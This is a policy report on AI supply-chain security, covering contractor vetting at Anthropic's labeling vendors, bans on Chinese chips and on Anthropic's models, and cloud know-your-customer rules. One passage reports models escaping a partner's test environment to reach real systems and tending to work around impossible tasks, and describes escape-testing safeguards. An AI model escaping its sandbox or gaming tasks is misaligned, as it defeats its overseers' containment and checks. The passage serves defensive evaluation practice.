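A duty to vet people can achieve little if the contract doesn't specify what the vetting must accomplish, as Anthropic's data-labeling vendors show. These vendors hire people to converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's feedback platforms without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic left the vetting of these people to the vendors. It later concluded that many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less capable of the weapon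 makers it worries about. It also wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example testing models for dangerous answers.

The filters were missing because of a mistake by Anthropic. A software setting meant for internal use turned them off, along with the record of what they would have caught. To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the saved conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

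Stricter screening would have reduced the danger while the filters were off, but Anthropic had little reason to demand it. Its February 2026 risk report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors with legitimate access exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, cut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. It says the contractors took no weights or customer data. thezvi thinks the most likely harm would have been distillation,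 in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers.

Anthropic could end this access quickly because the model had stayed on servers it controlled. A company that has lost its weights cannot do this. But the warning did not come from the vendors' required supervision of their staff, and a contract requiring prompt notice would have helped only if the vendors had noticed the problem.

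These contractors may or may not be connected with the forum members who, the press reported in April, had used Mythos Preview. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the vendor involved was unclear. Press reports mentioned borrowed credentials and information from the Mercor breach, but the published accounts of Anthropic's August report mention neither. According to SiliconANGLE, a person familiar with the group said it had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

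The Mercor breach exposed a different weakness in contracts. Those between an AI developer and its data supplier didn't cover the maintainers of LiteLLM, the open-source library through which the hackers got in. A developer could still have required Mercor to scan outside software before installing it. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it planned to do this for its own systems and to require records of where each package came from. Scanning might have caught the poisoned version of LiteLLM, depending on how quickly anyone recognized it as malicious. A developer could also have sent Mercor less information about its training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, which protected future projects but couldn't retrieve anything the hackers already had.

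Anthropic's experience with outside testers suggests that contracts work better when the developer can withhold something the supplier needs. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide security campaign, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It later admitted that the campaign had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". After its models reached real systems from a partner's test environment, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until its new practices were in place.

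Under some of those practices, the partner should have the model try to escape the sealed environment before a test, with close human supervision and no internet connection. The partner should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, because models tend to look for a way around impossible tasks. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that no internet exists. Anthropic can see some of the results because the model runs on its side of the connection, and it is preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

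An AI developer would find it much harder to pressure a cloud provider by pausing work with it than to pressure a tester that way, because the pause would stop the training run rather than delay an evaluation. Moving the run to another provider would mean finding thousands of available chips and copying the weights to another company's machines.

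## Barring a supplier or component from the whole chain

Governments also pass a simpler duty down the supply chain, which is to keep a named company's products out of whatever the government buys. A supplier has to know what is inside its products, including parts its own suppliers bought, but it can comply without fitting new locks, screening its staff or paying an assessor. Congress has imposed two such bans on Chinese electronics, and in 2026 the Defense Department used a related power against Anthropic.

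### Section 889 and Chinese telecom equipment

Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 covers telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and cameras and radios from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when customers use them for security purposes. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, treats it as the most notable of the bans that Congress has written into defense acts over the past decade.

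Under the section's supply ban, in force since August 2019, agencies may not buy a product or service in which this equipment is a substantial or essential component. Under its use ban, in force since August 2020, agencies may not sign a contract with a company that uses such equipment itself, even in work unrelated to the government. If developer A sells a chatbot to an agency, it can't use Huawei switches to deliver the service or to run its own sales office.

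The standard contract clause requires A to put the supply ban in every subcontract, but the use ban applies only to the company that signs with the government. Cloud provider B could therefore keep Huawei switches in an unrelated data center without breaching its contract with A. A still has to ask B some questions, because the use ban also covers services that rely on the banned equipment. It is debatable whether a Hikvision camera in building operator C's lobby is an essential component of the service A rents.

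Under section 889, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" and declare whether it uses banned equipment before it wins a contract. The company has to search the information it already has about who made its equipment, but it doesn't have to conduct an audit. The rules don't expressly let a company rely on a supplier's certificate, though many companies collect certificates to show that they asked. A contractor that discovers banned equipment during the contract must report it within one business day.

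### Section 5949 and chips from three Chinese makers

Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 extends this approach to chips from a foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), and two memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). It takes effect on December 23, 2027. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the government's general purchasing rules, proposed the details in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*. The Commerce or Defense secretary could later add companies connected to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

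Agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include the banned chips. For critical systems, which are mainly national security systems, they also may not buy a product that uses another product containing the chips. For example, the FAR Council says an agency can't buy a ground station for a critical system if the drone it controls contains a banned chip, even if the station itself has none.

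Section 5949 has no blanket ban on contractors' own use of the chips it covers, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips Unpacking Proposed Section 5949 Supply Chain Ban*. A company with those chips in its office computers can therefore still win federal contracts.

The proposed rule seems to matter more to AI developers when they run models for the government than when they train them. Model weights contain no chips, so an agency that buys only the weights probably isn't buying the memory in the training cluster. Access to a model on B's servers is different, because the proposed definition of an electronic service includes any service that uses electronic products. B could keep using servers it bought before the deadline and could repair them with banned chips. Commercial products with no available alternative would get an extra year, and agencies could grant renewable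 waivers of up to two years.

Contractors would have to pass the whole proposed semiconductor clause down to their subcontractors, including commercial suppliers. Unlike clause 7012, it would not exempt contracts solely for off-the-shelf items, and it would cover even the government's smallest purchases. The FAR Council's explanation limits the flow-down to subcontracts for electronic products and services, but the clause itself refers to "all subcontracts", so a cautious prime contractor might also include it in subcontracts unrelated to electronics.

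A company that designs chips with US technology and buys chips or manufacturing services from a banned maker would also have to tell its non-government customers which products contain that maker's chips. If chip seller D were such a company, a developer with no government contract could learn which of D's products in its cluster contain them.

### What a server maker would have to find out

The section 5949 proposal defines "reasonable inquiry" more broadly than the section 889 rules do. A company would check its own records and outside sources such as manufacturers' websites. If it still couldn't tell who made the chips, it would have to require its direct suppliers to make the same inquiry and certify the result, and those suppliers would have to require the same of theirs. A company acting in good faith could rely on a direct supplier's certificate unless it found a discrepancy or had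 reason to doubt it. The Commerce Department is also considering a public list of companies that have certified their products, which contractors could rely on in the same way.

Suppose server maker E builds a machine for B around D's accelerators. D knows who made the accelerators because it hired the foundry. The smaller parts are much harder to trace. The proposed definition of a semiconductor includes diodes and tiny sensors, so a large AI server could contain thousands of semiconductors, many of which only regulate power or control the fans. Suppose E buys 400 types of these parts through five distributors. The marking on a small chip usually identifies the brand but not the foundry, and the brand may have used two foundries for the same part. A distributor may know who sold it a reel of chips but not where they were made.

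E would have to get the answer from the chip companies, through the distributors, for all 400 types. The FAR Council estimates that a supplier would spend about four hours, or $380, checking one product. For E's server, that is 36 seconds per type. The council admits that the effort could vary substantially, and its estimate that 229,500 suppliers would have to check assumes five suppliers for each prime contractor. Companies that commented on an earlier notice had warned that banned parts can enter at almost every stage of manufacturing.

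The council considered requiring documents such as a hardware bill of materials, which lists every part in a product. It decided against this for now because of the cost and because the electronics industry makes little use of such lists. It also wouldn't require outside audits. If one distributor carelessly certified all 400 types, E, B and A could each pass the mistake upward in good faith, and the agency would receive a certificate from A that nobody had checked against any of the chips.

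If an engineer later took the server apart and published evidence that a power chip came from SMIC, A would have reason to doubt the certificate and 72 hours to report what it knew. Section 5949 allows a deadline of up to 60 days, but the council chose 72 hours to match other security rules. A company that reported banned chips in another company's product would be protected from civil liability and disqualification based on that report. To get the same protection for its own products, it would also have to show a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips.

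This protection gives suppliers a reason to report problems, but it doesn't cover lost sales. The council estimates that redesigning a product to remove banned chips would cost between $150,000 and $500,000. A small manufacturer that suspects a problem may prefer not to look closely, which is easier when the search is limited to information it can readily find. Knowingly false certificates could still lead to False Claims Act cases.

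Congress has tried other approaches in its defense acts. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes temporary waivers for contractors that use supply-chain mapping systems to find prohibited sources and promptly disclose them. Another provision of the act phases out the Defense Department's purchases of computers and printers from listed Chinese manufacturers by fiscal year 2029. That ban is much easier to follow because buyers need to know only who made the finished machine.

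### Banning an AI model

The same act bans "covered AI" from work on defense and intelligence contracts. The ban mainly targets the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. According to Freshfields, it also covers companies that High Flyer funds or supports, later models from the same group, and developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Freshfields expects that subcontractors will have to certify compliance. A tester such as G could breach the ban without dealing with DeepSeek if a software tool it bought ran on a DeepSeek model.

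The Defense Department wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.

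The department relied on two laws. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), at 41 U.S.C. 4713, has a broader definition that covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage an information technology product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both designations are dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

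The government described the ban's scope in very different ways. Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defense contractors, so on a literal reading they could no longer have rented Anthropic the computers it trains on. The department's formal order of March 5 was narrower. It required the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

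Many companies reacted before they knew which version applied. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner changed models for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

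### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California and the FASCSA designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on all commercial activity. She also held that section 3252 did not apply, because it concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

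Lin also found procedural failures. The secretary had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained no such discussion. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close".

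On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive. The majority saw nothing in FASCSA that required bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

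The rulings concern different statutes, so the California decision doesn't protect contractors from the FASCSA ban. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had to win only once to create a risk for companies that use Claude in federal work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who filed supporting briefs. The request was still pending on November 18, when the government urged the full court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).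 The designation remains in force unless the court or the department changes it.

### Whether a developer's influence over its model is a security risk

The department first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicted this. Anthropic delivers a fixed model to the department or its contractor and then can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a compromised update.

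This second argument is stronger, because a developer decides what its next model will refuse, and the buyer can't find every refusal by inspecting the weights. During oral argument, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority worried that a defense system built on Claude might fail at a critical moment, and cited earlier cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a developer creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

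But the department chooses when to install a new model, and both it and the cloud providers test each one first. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Tests are good at finding refusals on ordinary tasks, though they might miss behavior that a developer had deliberately hidden. The government also conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model of its kind. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other developers because it couldn't be trusted.

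That is a weak basis for singling out one developer. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover all of them. A developer that quietly trains in limits is more dangerous than one that announces the same limits, because the buyer isn't warned to go elsewhere, yet it is less likely to be designated. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

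The department could also have stopped buying Claude, but it replied that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor, because other companies could build Claude into what they sold. This is the best argument for a ban that passes down the chain, because the government has no contract with lower-tier suppliers. Lin answered that the department hadn't raised this problem in its original justification, and that ordinary rules already bar most subcontracts above $45,000 with suppliers that the government has formally disqualified. Under those rules, the government would have to show grounds for disqualifying Anthropic and give the company a chance to respond.

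### Proving that nobody used a banned product

A contractor now has to find out whether anyone working on its defense contracts uses Claude, directly or through another product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to expect requests for certificates and to check exactly what each one covers before signing. Software is in some ways harder to trace than chips, because a vendor can change the model behind its product without the customer noticing, and an engineer can paste a problem into a personal account. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

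| Ban | What a contractor may not supply | What it may not use itself | What passes to subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Systems in which the listed telecom or camera equipment is an important part | The same equipment, in any of its work | The supply ban only |
| Section 5949, as proposed | Electronics and IT services that include the listed makers' chips; for critical systems, also products that use others containing them | No general ban | The whole clause |
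| FASCSA designation of Anthropic | Anthropic's products, to the Defense Department | The same products, in work for the department | The ban on using them in that work |

Bans are much quicker and cheaper to pass down than security standards. G might need months and a six-figure budget to meet SP 800-171, but in an afternoon it could sign a statement that it doesn't use Claude. The prime contractor doesn't have to visit G or understand its network, but it also learns very little, because it has only G's word, and G may have only its software vendor's. Bans are also harder to verify, because an inspector can check whether the doors lock and the logs exist, but would have to examine every tool and every part to show that a product is absent.

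A ban is also no evidence of how well the remaining suppliers protect what they hold. Before the dispute, Anthropic had received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had approval for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified work. A contractor that replaces Claude with a model from a less secure developer complies with the designation, unless that developer is also barred.

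## Customer checks by cloud providers

Contract clauses, staff screening and bans protect a buyer from its suppliers, but governments also worry that suppliers may serve dangerous customers. A Chinese company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider, and a hacker can rent an ordinary server for a few dollars a month. Since 2021, US officials and researchers have proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules that would make cloud companies check their customers as banks do. The United States has not adopted a general rule of this kind.

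### How banks check customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of banks. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses and look more closely at high-risk ones. It must also find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury Department. For an individual, a bank normally collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, then checks them against documents or databases.

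Monitoring works well for money because a bank needs to know the amount, date, sender and recipient of every transfer to carry it out. Laundering often shows up in those records, for example when a corner shop deposits more cash than it could plausibly earn. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their deposits to stay under the limit, which bankers call structuring, and Congress made that a crime.

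Identity checks carry over from banking to cloud computing fairly easily, since a company that can afford a large cluster has already given its documents and ownership details to its bank. Monitoring carries over less well. A cloud provider's billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, but those records could be the same for a drug company and a hostile military.

Structuring, or splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, is harder with compute than with cash. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten small clusters at different companies are much less useful for training one large model than a single cluster of closely linked chips.

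Banking also shows that a rule may have little effect without enforcement. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and banks mostly ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Compliance is now widespread, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

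### A scheme for frontier-scale customers

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI when Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme in October 2023. Their scheme would cover only customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model. They suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the amount of compute used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, so that only a handful of companies would meet it. The government would adjust the threshold as training methods improved.

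A provider could calculate each customer's total compute from the chip-hours it bills. It might flag a customer at 50 percent and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off access at 100 percent if the checks weren't complete. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They also noted that customers usually negotiate orders this large with a sales team, so the provider would know about them in advance.

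The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, board members and owners, and the owners' nationalities and home addresses. It would check these against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile to the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need.

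Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. A seller can't recall an exported chip, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity. They would have barred only companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions, and only above the threshold.

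This argument is strongest before a training run finishes. Once a customer has trained a model and downloaded the weights, closing its account doesn't take the model away. Closing the account is only useful if the provider or the government recognizes the problem before then, which makes the quality of the checks much more important.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a much broader rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It covered all US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage, networks and similar resources. The definition included free trials and services that speed up websites, and it set no minimum amount of compute.

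Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program and collect every prospective customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify. The provider would have used the information it collected to determine which customers were foreign, then verified the identities of only those customers, through documents or other methods.

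For a corporate customer, the provider would also have to identify the beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. It would have to verify the identities of any foreign owners. Its program would have to specify when the provider would respond to a failed check by refusing the account, watching it more closely or closing it. The provider would keep its records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

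The rule would also extend these duties to foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent capacity from a US provider and rent it out to others. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that had an adequate identification program. If BIS asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to supply a copy. If the provider received evidence that a reseller wasn't following its program, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. US resellers would count as providers, so the rule would bind them directly.

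Separate AI provisions would require a provider to tell BIS when it knew or had reason to know that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS would define the technical conditions later. The provider would have 15 days to report, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024). Foreign resellers would have to report their own customers' training runs to the provider, which would forward the reports.

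Providers would certify each year that their programs complied, and would disclose how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. The Commerce secretary could exempt providers with good security practices. The secretary could also restrict accounts for a foreign customer or a whole country linked to cyberattacks. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. BIS expected unintentional violations would usually be civil matters.

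### Two executive orders and no final rule

The proposal rested on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign cloud customers. That effort stalled early in Joe Biden's presidency after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added the reports on AI training and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

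Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024, but the department didn't issue them before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and left his own 2021 order in place. The department could still use the 2021 order to require checks on a provider's direct foreign customers, but the order that called for the reseller and training provisions was no longer in force. A year later, members of Congress were still trying to require the department to write cloud KYC rules.

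### Objections and replies

Cost is a serious objection to the 2024 rule but a much weaker one to Egan and Heim's scheme. BIS estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes all 1,812 US telecom resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. BIS couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, a few very large providers would check a few very large customers, and the cost would be tiny compared with the price of the compute.

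The two plans also face different problems with false identities. Some commenters told BIS that skilled hackers would easily evade identity checks, and for small accounts this seems right. A hacker can use stolen payment details or break into an honest customer's account, which a check at sign-up won't detect. For large clusters, a front company with genuine papers is more likely. Egan and Heim replied that so few customers need frontier-scale compute that government investigators could examine suspicious ones individually. They also hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but the Treasury Department exempted US companies from it in March 2025, so a front company formed in Delaware no longer has to report its owners' names to the register.

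Privacy is a harder problem. Egan and Heim noted that providers already hold billing data and wouldn't need to see a customer's code or training data. That resolves the concern about providers, but foreign customers may be more worried about the US government. According to Allison and Triolo, the training reports would include details such as expected computing power, start and finish dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices and past breaches. French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the US plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance.

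Foreign customers might respond to these checks by leaving American cloud providers. Three American companies dominated the market and were difficult for most customers to avoid, but Chinese providers were competing in some countries. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to persuade other governments to adopt similar checks, and suggested that it could ultimately withhold chips from those that refused. Allison and Triolo suggested that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while cloud companies would only confirm that a report existed. This would ease fears about American surveillance, but it would do little if a government wanted its developers to stay hidden.

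Neither plan lets a provider fully verify a customer's purpose. Providers still rely largely on the customer's word, and confidential computing can prevent them from inspecting the data. Egan and Heim thought the type of cluster, its network connections and the chip-hours would give useful clues, but these can't show whether the finished model will write software for hospitals or for an army. Checks on ownership therefore matter more than customers' answers about purpose, because a company's ownership is at least partly on record.

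### The bills in Congress

Export law has traditionally not treated renting out computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licenses for it and penalize violations. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519, but the Senate hasn't passed it.

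According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access that it found could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act wouldn't itself require KYC checks, but once some foreign customers needed licenses, every provider would have a strong reason to find out who its customers were.

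Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a more direct KYC bill in January 2026. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require US providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would have to notify intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if a "specified foreign entity" was using their services. That term comes from the tax code, where it includes companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control.

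The draft's verification duty covers all foreign customers and has no compute threshold, although its title refers to companies training AI models. The draft would cut off a customer only if the Commerce secretary found that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity. It therefore wouldn't bar a Chinese company from training a frontier model in Virginia if the company didn't use the machines for hacking. It also doesn't mention resellers. Congress hasn't enacted the draft.

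In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That permission has some value because federal privacy law limits when providers can voluntarily share customers' records with the government, but a provider that never checked its customers would rarely have much to report.

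The AI OVERWATCH Act, which mainly restricts chip sales to China, is the most likely of these bills to pass soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a revised version would also ban remote access to the most advanced chips. On December 3, the act won the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to be included in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Neither chamber had passed the final defense bill by December 4. All of these bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

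### The gap inside the United States

BIS's November 2026 export rule, which requires chip sellers to find out whom a foreign data center serves, doesn't by its terms cover data centers in the United States. National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, and export regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Chips that B installs in Virginia haven't left the United States, so the new restriction doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents them.

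A Chinese company's plan to rent a large cluster can stop the sale of the chips if the cluster is in Malaysia, but not if it is in Virginia. The domestic gap is less dangerous in some ways, because US authorities can subpoena B's records or order it to stop serving a sanctioned customer. But they first need a reason to investigate, and no law requires B to tell them that a foreign company is training a frontier model on its machines.

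The pending bills may not close the gap. Eastland describes the AI OVERWATCH Act's remote-access provisions as aimed at overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act looks more promising because it would regulate access to the chips wherever they are, but BIS would still have to write the rules.

US sanctions bar American companies, including cloud providers, from serving people and organizations on the Treasury Department's blocked list, companies that blocked parties own by half or more, and in most cases customers in heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. Providers can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake, so large ones screen names and block connections from those countries. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) noted that the proposed customer identification rule would have added to these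 requirements.

Export rules also bar Americans from knowingly supporting certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence agencies. In May 2025, BIS warned that this ban could cover helping to train AI models for them, wherever the chips are. Both sets of rules prohibit particular dealings but leave providers to decide how to detect them. They set no standard for identity documents and require no routine reports on training runs. In comments on the 2021 order, industry groups and others told the department that providers had no uniform practice and usually asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment.

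The same is true for American customers, whom the 2024 rule largely did not cover. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, buying enough compute to train a frontier model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, contains no such requirement.

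### What B must ask

Suppose developer A, an American company, wants to rent 20,000 chips in Virginia from cloud provider B. The law requires B only to avoid dealing with a sanctioned party, which in practice means screening A's name and its main owners. B will probably ask much more, because it needs to know that A can pay. It doesn't have to ask what A is training, and it wouldn't have had to under the 2024 rule either.

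That rule would also have required B to verify any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of A or exercised substantial control over it. Without such control, an investor with 24 percent would not have counted, and neither would five investors from the same country with 15 percent each.

A cloud provider knows much less about who uses its services when it sells through a reseller. Suppose a company in Singapore opens an account on the provider's website and rents capacity to its own customer. Nobody at the provider has met either of them. Today, the provider must avoid serving sanctioned parties, even indirectly, so it has good reason to ask the company whether it resells, where its customers are and how it screens them. No rule requires the company to give the provider its customers' names.

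Under the 2024 rule, B would have had to obtain H's written identification program and end the relationship if evidence showed that H wasn't following it. B would have learned how H checked its customers but not necessarily who they were, except when H reported a training run. This would have worked much like a defense flow-down, with B relying on what H said about its own compliance. But B has an advantage over a prime contractor because it runs the machines. It can see that H's account is using thousands of linked chips, demand an explanation and shut the chips off.

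The rule's duties also seemed to cover only the first foreign reseller, because BIS defined a "foreign reseller" as a foreign company that had an account with a US provider. H, which had an account with the US provider B, would have had to verify its customer J. If J then rented the capacity to someone else, J would not have counted as a foreign reseller, since it had no account with B, and would have had no program to submit. B could have closed this gap by contract, for example by forbidding H's customers to resell or by requiring H to name anyone using more than a set number of chips.

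| Customer | What B must do today | 2024 proposed rule | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company training a frontier model | Avoid sanctioned parties | Collect basic details; verify foreign beneficial owners | Verify the company and its owners; ask about purpose |
| Foreign company training a frontier model | Avoid sanctioned parties; not knowingly support certain military or weapons work | Verify the company and its foreign owners; report the run if the model meets BIS's conditions | The same checks as for an American company; report it if it matches a high-risk profile |
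| Foreign customer renting one small server | Avoid sanctioned parties | Verify the customer | No additional check |
| Customer of a foreign reseller | Avoid serving sanctioned parties indirectly | Make the reseller verify the customer and report large training runs | Investigate the customer where relevant, if the total passes the threshold |

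## Due diligence by chip sellers on a data center's customers

Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies that sell AI chips to foreign data centers to find out whether those data centers rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The US government never adopted a similar 2024 proposal, which would have required cloud providers to learn how their foreign resellers check their customers.

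BIS has restricted shipments of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the chips. Data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably ended up in China.

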